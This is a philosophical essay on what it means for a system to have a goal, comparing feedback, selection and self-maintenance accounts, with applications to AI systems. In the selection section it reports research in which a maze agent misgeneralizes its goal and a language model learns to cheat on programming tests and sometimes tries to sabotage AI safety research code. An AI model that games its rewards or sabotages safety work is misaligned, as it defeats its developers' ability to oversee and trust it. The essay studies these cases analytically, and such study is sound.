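A regulator can also have a set point at which it never settles. If we raise the gain from 0.5 to 2.5, the temperature goes from 10 to 35, then to −2.5, then to 53.75, and each error is 1.5 times as large as the one before. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this overshooting to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient's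 goal is still to drink, so we can't define a goal as the state in which a feedback system ends up.

### Taylor's criticism and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected to most of the definitions in the 1943 paper. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object behaves whenever things move around it. He also noted that the 1943 paper defines purpose using the word "correlation", which it never defines. Ordinarily, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a car that runs out of petrol outside a church has reached a definite correlation in space with the church, but the church was not its goal.

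Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo uses up its fuel as reliably as it approaches the ship. Perhaps we say its goal is to hit the ship only because we know what navies want torpedoes for.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were steering it instead of a human driver.

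The example shows why we might want one analysis for both cars, since the man has to jump out of the way of either. It does not answer Taylor's question about how to identify the goal, because the description of the car already includes its purpose. Feedback gives a better answer. When the ship turns, the torpedo turns too, but it does not adjust to keep its fuel use on track. We can find this out by experiment without knowing what the navy wants.

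Taylor held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though either may be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This view fits human behaviour well, but it excludes kidneys and thermostats. It also makes the question about AI harder, because we would need to know whether a machine has beliefs and desires before we could say whether it has goals.

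### Plasticity, persistence and the marble

A system can follow the same equation as the regulated room without having a goal. Suppose a glass of milk comes out of the refrigerator at 10 degrees, sits in a room at 20, and closes half the gap every few minutes. It warms to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, as the regulated room did, but the milk has no goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the milk as passive because its heat comes from the room, and the marble in the bowl because whoever lifted it supplied its energy. But this test also excludes a hawk that soars on rising air in search of prey.

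Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel over the following decades, explained goal-directedness by how a system copes with disturbances. Sommerhoff wanted a single account for people, organisms that can't form intentions, and machines. Roughly, he defined an action as directed at an outcome if it suits the circumstances and would have changed to produce the same outcome had the circumstances been somewhat different.

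Nagel used two conditions, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, sets out clearly:

- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
- Persistence: when a disturbance within a certain range would otherwise prevent the outcome, the system makes changes that compensate for it.

Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less, and after heavy sweating the reverse happens. The system is plastic because it can reach 90% from above or below, and persistent because its response matches the size and direction of the disturbance.

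The marble is plastic and persistent too, so to exclude it Nagel added a third condition, which he called "orthogonality". It is unrelated to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and "independence condition" is a clearer name. The condition requires that, within limits, any value of one of the variables governing the system is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble fails it because the force pulling the marble back depends directly on how far up the side it is, so the two can't vary separately.

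Bedau tries several readings of this condition and finds that each one either includes things without goals or excludes things that have them. If the system merely needs two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it needs two independent forces that restore the outcome, a pendulum with a steel bob qualifies once we put a magnet under it. If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, the blood does not qualify, because the kidneys and muscles work properly only when their response matches the disturbance.

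Nagel's final version allowed this match if the system itself produces it. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed, so the link between them comes from how people assembled the machine and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how its system is put together, because nothing brings the marble back if we smash the bowl.

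Defenders of the feedback account could say that the bowl pushes the marble directly, while the governor's arms only adjust a valve that controls a much larger flow of energy. Requiring such indirect control would exclude the marble and the pendulums, but perhaps not the weathering of rock. Rock weathers faster in a warmer climate and takes more carbon dioxide out of the air, which cools the climate over very long periods, but few people would say that the rock has a goal.

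Bedau concludes that no condition of this sort will work, because the marble's behaviour has no value. A marble in a bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if an animal used it as an organ of balance, since its behaviour would then be good for the animal. This account fits the examples from biology, but it is less useful for assessing AI. A machine that persistently pursued an outcome that was good for nobody, including itself, might not count as having a goal in Bedau's sense, but it would be just as hard to stop as a machine that did.

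### Dried-up streams and empty mouseholes

The 1943 account has trouble explaining a salmon whose natal stream has dried up, because a stream that no longer exists can't send signals. One possible solution is to treat the salmon like a thermostat, which can work towards 20 degrees in a room that has never been that warm because its set point is stored inside the device. If the salmon compares the water around it with some record of its home stream, it can search for a match even when none exists. But the account then no longer relies only on observable behaviour, because it also needs something inside the fish that stands for the goal.

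Another way to handle failure is to appeal to what the system would have done. Tugby discusses an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but no mouse comes out. We could say the cat's goal is to catch a mouse because, if a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it until catching it. But if a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone after that just as persistently, even though it isn't crouching there to get cream.

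The cat might also have the goal and yet fail the test. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the cat's owner would offer it salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. We could revise the test to say that the cat would catch the mouse if no obstacle intervened, but we can't list every possible obstacle in advance. If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the revised test is a tautology.

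Okasha thinks it is better to appeal directly to what is inside the system than to rely on behaviour alone. The biologist Ernst Mayr had already said that an inner program makes a process goal-directed, and that feedback only makes it more precise. Tugby suggests instead that goal-directedness may be a real property of some systems that can't be defined in simpler terms, and that it explains what they would do in other circumstances.

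Experiments on behaviour are still useful despite these problems. If a coding agent keeps repairing a program after each failed test, we have good evidence that it is working toward something. But its behaviour fits "make the program work" and "make the tests pass" equally well until it finds a way to pass the tests without fixing the program. Further experiments can distinguish those two goals, but there will be other pairs of goals that both fit all the results.

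### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock of Duke University have revived the idea that plasticity and persistence are the marks of goal-directed behaviour. Their field theory attributes both to a field, a larger physical structure that surrounds the system and directs it. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) gives the example of a sea turtle that finds its natal beach by following the earth's magnetic field. Wherever the turtle starts, and however far it strays, the field directs it back. The turtle needs a brain to respond to the field, but the information about the route comes from outside. Field theory does not require backward causation, because the field is already present when it directs the turtle.

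Dung beetles use the Milky Way to walk in straight lines. A beetle that has collected a ball of dung needs to get away from the pile before other beetles steal the ball. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles became disoriented, while those that could see the Milky Way walked straight. The beetle's nerves and muscles alone would not explain this difference.

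Babcock and McShea also apply the theory to the parts of an organism. In an embryo, chemical gradients direct the cells within them, so each gradient is a field outside the cell but inside the embryo. They even treat Arctic mosquitoes as a field. In summer, mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herd moves toward places with fewer of them.

The main objection is that fields are everywhere, which makes the concept too permissive. Babcock and McShea accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally, and that the bank of a lake directs the rain that runs down it. They reply that "field" is no more permissive than "mechanism", a concept scientists find useful. They also hold that goal-directedness comes in degrees. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) breaks it down into at least two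 partly independent components, so a system could score high on one and low on another.

García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, argues that degrees do not capture the most important difference. He distinguishes "terminal" processes, which run down toward equilibrium as physics leads us to expect, from "targeted" ones, which use those same tendencies to stay away from it. Living things are targeted, and they produce some of their own guidance. This distinction separates the marble from the kidneys much better than a difference of degree does. A thermostat is harder to classify, because it keeps a room away from equilibrium with the cold air outside but does nothing to maintain itself.

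Field theory may be right that so many things are goal-directed, but if so, knowing that a system is goal-directed does little to help us judge whether it is dangerous. In *Agency as internal control* (2024), Babcock and McShea themselves separate goal-directedness from agency, arguing that an agent also needs the right kind of internal organization, which gives it some control over what it does. To predict whether an AI system will seek power, we probably need to know about this control as well as the system's goals.

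### Six systems and the reverse question

The original feedback account excludes the marble because it is passive, but it is harder to exclude under later versions. The torpedo clearly has a goal, but strictly speaking that goal is the source of the noise, not the ship, so a noisy decoy can draw the torpedo away. The bacterium corrects its course in response to changes in the concentration of food around it, so its goal is richer water. Survival may explain why bacteria have this ability, but no signal about survival steers the bacterium.

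A chess program responds to each of its opponent's moves and can reach checkmate by a huge number of routes, so it has a goal during a game. It also predicts much further ahead than the cat. Neither ability gives it a goal outside the game, because nothing outside the game affects which move it chooses.

The language model that answers a single question is the hardest of the six to classify. It produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, but this is feedback only in the broad sense. If the model writes out a proof, finds a mistake and fixes it, it has a goal while it makes the correction. If it gives a good answer on the first try, it is more like the snake, because nothing it does depends on whether the answer succeeds. The agent that repairs software has a goal in the full sense, because it acts, checks the result and acts again. Feedback during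 training does not give the finished network a goal, because nothing corrects the network once training stops.

The thermostat shows that a system can have a goal with almost no capability. In principle, the feedback account also allows a system to be very capable without any goal. Grace's household robot, with its enormous stock of reflexes, might do many jobs well without measuring how far it was from finishing any of them. A model that answered thousands of different questions correctly at the first attempt would be another example.

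Such systems still have trouble with unexpected changes. Suppose we know that a room at 20 degrees loses 1 degree a minute. A heater with no thermometer can keep it at 20 by adding 1 degree a minute. If the loss rises to 3 degrees a minute, the heater still adds only 1, and the room cools by 2 degrees every minute. The regulator with the thermometer would stop the fall at 14. It can respond to a change that nobody anticipated, even though it is no better at heating.

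This supports Soares's argument that long projects full of surprises require something like goals. But under the feedback account, goals belong to particular loops, and a capable system may have many loops without one goal that governs them all. The human body regulates its water, temperature and blood sugar by different means, and no single target covers all three. If an AI system corrects its errors while writing code, searching for a document and booking a flight, it has goals by that account, but it may not have an overriding goal that lasts from one task to the next.

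### A set point is not a maximum

The regulator also shows that a system can have a goal without being a maximizer. It adds heat below 20 degrees and removes it above 20, whereas a heater that maximized warmth would run at full power all the time.

A defender of the argument about AI could still describe the regulator as maximizing closeness to 20 degrees, by giving each temperature x a utility of −(x − 20)². But as with Shah's twitching creature, being able to write down a utility function doesn't show that the system tries to maximize it. With the window open, the regulator leaves the room at 18 degrees indefinitely. It doesn't look for a way to gain the missing 2 degrees, because it only measures the temperature and adds half the difference.

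A system that maximized closeness to 20 degrees would shut the window if it could. It might then insulate the walls and secure fuel for the winter, and like Bostrom's paperclip-maker it might keep checking that the thermometer was accurate. But on the feedback account, a system can have a goal without searching for the best way to reach it.

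## Goals as products of selection

On the selection account, the purpose of a part or behaviour is the effect that explains why it is there. A thermostat, for example, might be there to keep the occupants comfortable or to stop the pipes from freezing. Opening a window reveals which temperature it holds, but not why anyone installed it. Tugby calls the selection account the dominant theory of function in the philosophy of biology, though he doubts that it covers every function. The account matters for AI because developers make capable systems by a process that keeps whatever works. If such a process is enough to create goals, then almost every capable system will have them.

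### Wright's formula and its biological versions

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood and making a thumping sound are both consequences of having a heart. But animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump, so only pumping is the function. The formula also covers artefacts. A chair is there because it is comfortable to sit on, since that is why somebody made it.

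The philosopher Christopher Boorse showed that the formula is too broad. In one of his examples, a laboratory hose leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, and knocking him out was a consequence of the leak. Both conditions hold, but nobody would say that the leak is there for the purpose of knocking him out.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a particular kind of history. For Neander, a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did to help the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, which caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Millikan's broader definition requires that an item be a copy of earlier items and that it exist partly because they performed the function. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function.

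Zebra stripes are the usual example. Biting flies tend not to land on striped surfaces, so striped zebras suffered fewer bites than plain ones and left more descendants, which is why zebras have stripes today. We can explain the stripes by their effect without backward causation, because the effect is one that stripes had on flies in the past.

These definitions also explain malfunction. A part has its function because of its history, even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function. A broken arm still has the functions of an arm. A part can have a function that it rarely performs. In Millikan's example, the function of a sperm cell is to fertilize an egg, although hardly any do. This is an advantage over the feedback account. When a salmon's natal stream has dried up, its homing behaviour still has the function of bringing it to a place to breed, and we don't have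 to find a signal coming from the stream.

### Missing histories and old ones

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate's heart pumps blood as well as the original's does. But the duplicate has no ancestors, so the selection account implies that pumping is not its heart's function and that the heart would not be malfunctioning if it stopped beating, which many people find absurd.

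Defenders reply that they are not trying to capture everything people would call a function. Justin Garson, whose version of the account appears below, follows Millikan in offering a theoretical definition, like the definition of water as H₂O. An imaginary heart does not refute this definition, just as an imaginary liquid that only resembles water does not refute the chemistry. Defenders can give the same reply to the complaint that William Harvey, long before Darwin, knew what hearts were for, because people could also recognize water long before they knew its composition.

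This may be a good defence of the account as a theory of function, but the duplicate is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the account to predict what an AI system will do. Training and a random number generator could, by chance, produce exactly the same network. On this account, only the trained network has parts with functions. Yet the two would give the same answers and, if they were dangerous, do the same damage. So if goals are supposed to help us predict behaviour, a goal can't consist in a history of selection, though such a history can be good evidence that a system has one.

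Functions also change. In one possible history given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, feathers first spread because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept bodies warm, and later because they helped control flight. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore proposed that only recent selection determines a trait's function. This explains why the eyes of fish that have long lived in darkness no longer have the function of seeing, but critics object that "recent" is vague. A new use may also seem like a function before selection has had time to act on it. Boorse thinks that digging nests is clearly a function of a sea turtle's flippers, whether or not they evolved for digging.

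A language model has a similar history. Its developers first train it to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly, and often then to complete tasks such as repairing software. A part that once helped predict what a character in a novel would say might now help work out what a user wants. If only recent selection determines function, that part has a new function even if it has hardly changed.

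### When selection changes its own conditions

The zebra example assumes that flies always avoid stripes. Christie, Brusse and colleagues argued in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?* (2022) that the selection account depends on simple cases like this. They imagine flies that evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common. Stripes would then reduce bites only because most animals in the area are plain, and if stripes became common, they would attract flies. The selection account would still give stripes the function of reducing bites, but this leaves out that stripes succeeded because they were rare.

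Red-headed Gouldian finches in northern Australia are aggressive and take nesting holes from black-headed ones, which put more effort into raising their young. Biologists model such contests with the Hawk-Dove game. Let V be the value of the nesting hole and C the cost of losing a fight. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets all of V, two Doves get V/2 each on average, and two Hawks get (V − C)/2 each.

If V is 2 and C is 8, two Hawks average −3 each. When a quarter of the birds are Hawks, a Hawk averages ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 2 = 0.75, and a Dove averages ¾ × 1 = 0.75. Neither type has an advantage, so the proportions are stable. If half the birds were Hawks, a Hawk would average −0.5 and a Dove 0.5, and Hawks would become rarer. In the wild, there is roughly one red-headed finch for every three black-headed ones.

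On the selection account, the function of the red-headed finches' aggression is to defeat rivals for nesting holes. Christie and colleagues object that this does not explain why a quarter of the finches are aggressive, or why the two types coexist. Explaining these facts requires knowing that aggression benefits a bird less as it becomes more common. The objection is serious because defenders recommend the account on the grounds that functions explain why traits exist.

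Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function is only part of the explanation of a trait. Even in the simple case of the zebras, a full explanation would include the genes involved and the other patterns that were available. Okasha requires only that we can infer the function from the full history, not that we can also infer the history from the function. In the finches, selection has reached a stable balance in which each bird's behaviour is as good a response as any to what the others do, so Okasha sees no difficulty in assigning functions.

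Okasha thinks the account does fail where selection never reaches a stable outcome. Male side-blotched lizards in California have three mating strategies, marked by throat colour. Orange males defend large territories and beat the less aggressive blue males. Blue males beat yellow males, which look like females and sneak into other males' territories. Yellow males beat orange ones, so the proportions of the three rise and fall in a cycle. At any time, most of the lizards are using a strategy that selection is working against. The account gives each strategy a function because each was sometimes advantageous, which Okasha thinks is a mistake.

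According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Garson replies that Christie and colleagues expect functions to explain the wrong thing. Someone who asks what a trait is for often needs to know about a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even when the full explanation is more complicated. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* (Shea 2024) similarly limits the task of functions to picking out the outcomes that natural selection has systematically stabilized. Both replies seem reasonable, but they weaken the account's claim to explain why a trait is there.

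AI training can have the same complication. When a chess program learns by playing against copies of itself, the value of an opening depends on how the copies currently respond to it, and each improvement changes their responses. Okasha's argument suggests that we can say what a learned habit is for if the program's play stabilizes, but there may be no answer if the program keeps cycling through habits that beat one another.

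### Selection within one lifetime

Natural selection takes generations, but brains acquire new abilities within a single life. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, therefore drops the requirement that traits be copied. In his theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that led it either to multiply more than its rivals in a population or to outlast them, which Garson calls differential retention.

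Garson's main example comes from experiments that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel did on kittens in the 1960s. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, over the next few months most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, and they still don't respond to the other eye after it is uncovered. Disuse alone can't explain this, because when both eyes are covered, the neurons go on responding to both. The connections from the open eye appear to displace those from the closed one. The surviving connections have not reproduced, but they are there because they carried visual information, so Garson concludes that carrying it is their function.

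Learning by trial and error works in a similar way. If a rat runs, jumps and pulls a lever, but gets food only for pulling the lever, it will pull the lever more often. On Garson's theory, this process gives lever-pulling the function of producing food, even if no rat had ever encountered a lever before.

Garson argues that philosophers accept natural selection as a source of functions because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and makes sense of malfunction. Competition between synapses does the same three things, he argues, so anyone who accepts natural selection as a source of functions should accept synaptic competition as one too. He does not argue that processes like synaptic competition closely resemble evolution.

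The theory may imply that rocks have functions. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because they resist erosion, but resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson first answered that the rocks do not form a population, because one rock's survival does not affect another's. Critics then proposed rocks that grind against each other in a tumbler, where one rock's survival does affect another's. In a later paper, Garson required the members of a population to be of the same type and to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. Two mice that run for the same food pellet meet this definition, but rocks in a tumbler don't.

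The theory implies that a single part can have conflicting functions. Evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing things such as food and sex, but in an addict, learning may have given it the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson accepts this and points out that natural selection can also produce conflicts when it acts on individuals and groups at once. The stages of a language model's training could produce similar conflicts.

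### Does gradient descent select anything?

Developers train nearly all current AI systems by gradient descent. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and a formula called the loss measures how bad its outputs are. At each step the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

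θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in each direction, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose there is one parameter, w, with a loss of (w − 3)² and η = 0.1. Starting from 0, w moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and gradually approaches 3. We can rewrite this rule as w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.2(3 − w(t)), which has the same form as the rule for the regulated room.

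Garson denies that Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other, creates functions by itself, because nothing competes. Gradient descent also strengthens and weakens connections, so it may seem to belong in the same category. This similarity supports the view that gradient descent is not selection. There is only one network, and the algorithm calculates how to change each weight rather than choosing among rival values. If a developer made a hundred slightly different copies of a network, kept the ten best and repeated the process, that would be selection on anyone's definition.

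But Garson's own argument for extending the theory seems to apply to gradient descent. Suppose a network has a part that tracks which brackets are still open in a piece of code, and the part is there because tracking brackets lowered the loss. If it also responds to semicolons, that is an accident, and if it loses count in a very long file, that is a malfunction. So gradient descent does the three things for which Garson values selection. A critic could reply that without the population requirement, the rocks on the beach would have functions again. Perhaps another condition could exclude them, since a rock lasts because of what it is made of, while the bracket-tracker lasts because of its effect on the network's output. But adding that condition would change the theory further.

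There may even be something like a population inside the network. Suppose a network should output 1, and its output is 2a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two parts that both start at 0. If the loss is the square of the error, gradient descent increases a twice as fast as b, because a has twice the effect on the output. Training stops when a is 0.4 and b is 0.2, so the first part supplies 0.8 of the output and the second 0.2. Without the first part, b would have grown to 1. The remaining error acts as a shared resource, because whatever error one part corrects can no longer strengthen the other. The stronger part is much like the kitten's open eye, although here the weaker part survives.

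Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, fits Garson's theory even better. A developer might have a language model write eight answers to the same math problem, then raise the probability of the ones that scored well. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely, which is close to what happens with the rat and the lever.

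Even if neither process counts as selection, the parts of a trained network could get functions indirectly. Millikan distinguishes direct functions from derived ones. A thing has a derived function when a mechanism produced it in order to perform the mechanism's own function. Developers keep and copy training algorithms because these algorithms produce useful networks, so the parts of those networks would have derived functions. It is therefore reasonable to say that the parts of a trained network have functions, but it doesn't follow that the network has a goal.

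### What training rewards and what the system pursues

The plankton that move up and down to keep the light around them constant show how much a behavior's goal can differ from its function. Wright said that we can discover their goal by experimenting with artificial light. The function is the benefit that explains the movement. Wright suggested that this was oxygen supply, but Okasha reports that the leading hypothesis is protection from predators. Light and danger usually change together in a lake, so selection could favor following the light without producing an animal that tracked danger itself. The plankton would still follow artificial light, whether or not it kept them safe.

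According to Okasha, light can be the goal and safety the function because light does not cause safety. But when a behaviour achieves its goal and the goal then causes the benefit, the goal also helps the organism, so it can be called the function as reasonably as the benefit can. Which link in such a causal chain we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) reports a well-known experiment with this structure. An AI agent moved through mazes that contained keys and chests. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest, although the extra keys earned nothing.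 Like most research on such failures at the time, the experiment used a small agent in a simple game.

In training, picking up a key led to opening a chest, which led to the reward. Every link in this chain helps explain why the agent acquired the behaviour, so on the selection account we can say the behaviour is for getting keys, for opening chests, or for earning rewards. We can't tell from this history which of these the agent will pursue when one no longer leads to the next. We have to change the maze to find out, as Wright proposed changing the light. Even then the answer is uncertain. The agent could find keys in mazes it had never seen, which suggests that getting keys was a goal, but a simple habit of heading for any key in sight might produce much the same behaviour.

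*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports similar evidence from language models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating would earn the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, sometimes trying to sabotage code for AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

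This differs from the case of the keys, because the sabotage was not a step toward the reward. It is also unclear whether the model had a lasting goal or had picked up a general pattern of bad conduct. But in both versions of the experiment, training rewarded cheating and the model learned to cheat, while its other inclinations depended on the instructions. We could not have predicted that difference from the rewarded behaviour alone.

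### Functions without a goal

Okasha observes that functions belong to traits, while goals can belong to whole organisms. For example, a swallow's wing has the function of helping the bird fly, but the goal of reaching a warmer place belongs to the swallow. Similarly, a network could contain thousands of parts that training kept because they lowered the loss, without the network having a low loss or anything else as its goal. After training, the network usually has no access to the loss.

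Tugby would object to this way of putting it, because he thinks a part has a function only if it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it. On this view, the parts of a network without goals could not have functions. We could answer that the relevant system includes the developers and users, whose goals the parts serve. But if Tugby is right, we have to find out whether a system has a goal before we can say that its parts have functions, and the selection account can't help us infer goals from capability.

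The selection account classifies some of the six test systems more clearly than the feedback account. The marble has no history of selection, so nothing about it has a function. The torpedo's steering has the function of hitting ships, because that is why engineers chose it. A torpedo that follows a noisy decoy is still pursuing its goal, the source of the noise, but its steering has failed to perform its function. The bacterium's goal is richer water, while the function of its swimming is to obtain food, and perhaps to help it survive and reproduce.

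A chess program that learned by playing has parts whose function is to help it win. None of these parts has the function of protecting the program's power supply or obtaining more computers, because events beyond the board did not affect which parts training kept. This is mildly reassuring, but the example of the agent with the keys shows that a function does not determine what a system will do in new circumstances.

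The account gives the same result for the language model that answers one question and the agent that repairs software if both use the same network, because the network's parts have the same history and therefore the same functions. Yet only the agent checks its work and keeps trying until the software runs. How training shaped the shared network therefore can't be what gives the agent a goal that the question-answerer lacks.

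## Goals as self-maintenance

On the organizational account, a system has purposes only if its activity helps maintain the conditions of its own existence. A heart meets this condition because it keeps alive the body that keeps it alive, whereas a torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds. A system's purposes therefore depend on what it must do now to go on existing, not on its ancestry or any target a designer gave it.

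### From Kant to closure

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) discusses the version of this idea that Immanuel Kant published in 1790. Kant thought organisms resemble artefacts because both have an intricate order that looks designed. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no artefact could do. Unlike the parts of a knife, the parts of an organism are means and ends for one another. A tree's roots supply its leaves with water, for example, and the leaves feed the roots. Kant called organisms natural purposes, though he struggled to reconcile this with a physics whose laws involve no purposes.

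Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, describe how later writers tried to turn Kant's idea into science. In the 1960s the psychologist Jean Piaget described an organism as a circular network of processes that keeps rebuilding its own parts while matter and energy flow through it. He called this circularity closure. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a similar idea under the name autopoiesis, or "self-making". For example, a cell makes its membrane, and the membrane holds together the molecules that make it. Maturana and Varela held that autopoietic systems have no goals and that talk of goals is at most an aid to research.

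Mossio and Bich think organisms have purposes, but they accept that a cycle of causes is not enough to show purpose. In the water cycle, clouds produce rain, rain fills rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lakes give rise to clouds. Each stage helps sustain the others, yet few people would say that rain falls in order to refill the lakes.

Mossio and Bich exclude the water cycle by using the concept of a constraint, which is something that shapes a process and is conserved while doing so. A pipe directs a flow of water and is still the same pipe afterwards. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed by it. Constraints need to last only as long as the process they shape. Most constraints in organisms wear out fairly soon, so the organism has to keep making new ones.

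A set of constraints has closure if each constraint depends on others in the set for its production or upkeep and also helps maintain others in the set. The dependence can be indirect, and it doesn't have to cover everything a constraint needs. An animal, for example, has to get food and oxygen from outside.

The water cycle lacks closure because the slope of the ground shapes the flow, but the cycle does not produce the slope. A river does deepen its own bed, but the water would keep cycling even if it didn't. In a cell, by contrast, the enzymes would soon be gone if the activity they make possible stopped.

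### What a heart has to do

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, use closure to define functions. A part has a function in a system if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It contributes to maintaining the system's organization.
- The system's organization produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces different parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

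The heart meets all three conditions. It helps to maintain the body by pumping blood, which brings nutrients and oxygen to the tissues, including the lungs, and takes away their waste. The body in turn maintains the heart, whose muscle dies without the oxygen that the lungs take in. The liver and kidneys contribute to the body's maintenance in other ways, which satisfies the third condition.

There is a heart in this body today partly because it pumped blood yesterday. This fits Wright's formula, that a thing is there because of what it does, but the explanation covers one lifetime instead of generations of ancestors. It can therefore apply to Davidson's duplicate, the man whom lightning assembled by chance. The 2009 definition causes a slight difficulty because it requires the body to produce the heart, and the duplicate's body did not produce its first one. A later version requires only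 that the body maintain the heart, which the duplicate's body does from the first beat.

The same loop yields a standard of success and failure. A body will cease to exist unless its parts do certain things, so those things are what the parts are supposed to do, whether or not anybody is watching. No such standard applies to a marble in a bowl, which is still a marble if it leaves the bowl. For Mossio and colleagues, a part such as a failing heart malfunctions when the body still maintains it and still has many different parts, but the part no longer makes its contribution to keeping the body going.

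A person who loses their sight can survive by finding food and getting around in other ways. Mossio and colleagues call each way of staying alive a regime of self-maintenance. The eyes have a function in any regime that relies on sight, even though people can survive without it. Oxygen, food and gravity also help keep a body alive, but the body doesn't produce them, so they are useful to it without having functions.

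The definition can be surprisingly broad. Mossio and colleagues allow that the sound of the heart might have a secondary function in a society with doctors, because it helps them diagnose patients and so keep hearts beating. A nose might likewise have a secondary function of holding up glasses.

A candle flame is a harder case because it helps to maintain the conditions it needs. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizes the wax and draws in fresh air. In 2009 Mossio and colleagues accepted that a flame has a minimal form of closure, but denied that its parts have functions, since they all contribute to a single pattern. This leaves open whether the flame as a whole has a purpose, which Mossio and Bich did not settle for such simple systems.

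### Regulation

Bich came to think that an account based on closure alone includes too much and explains too little, and argues this in *Organisational teleology 2.0* (2024). Such an account gives no firm reason to exclude whirlpools, or the rolling cells that form in a thin layer of water heated from below. It also treats success as all or nothing. An organism achieves its end if it is alive and fails if it is dead, which leaves no room for a mistake that the organism survives and corrects.

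Bich therefore adds regulation. A regulatory constraint acts on other constraints in ways that depend on conditions inside or outside the system. For example, enzymes called kinases switch other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule is present. Cells also carry out some activities only when needed, such as breaking down glucose when their energy supply is low or making particular proteins.

Bich's *Biological Organization* uses the bacterium *Synechococcus* to show why a cell has to coordinate its activities. The bacterium gets energy from light and takes nitrogen from its surroundings, but the oxygen it releases by day is toxic to the enzyme it needs to capture nitrogen. An internal clock separates the two activities, so the cell uses light by day and captures nitrogen at night. Without the clock, a cell with otherwise the same parts would disrupt its own nitrogen capture.

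Requiring regulation excludes the whirlpool, which has at most one constraint and nothing to regulate it with. Bich leaves open whether ecosystems qualify, since nobody has shown that they could not regulate themselves in the required way.

Bich distinguishes regulation from feedback by drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction, made in the 1950s, between having a purpose and serving one. A thermostat serves the purposes of the people in the house, and it would hold 20 degrees just as well if that temperature ruined it. The mechanism that keeps a mammal warm also corrects errors, but the mammal built it, repairs it, and would die without it. For Bich, the mammal has a goal because its regulation is part of an organization that maintains itself.

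### Habits and a hidden toy

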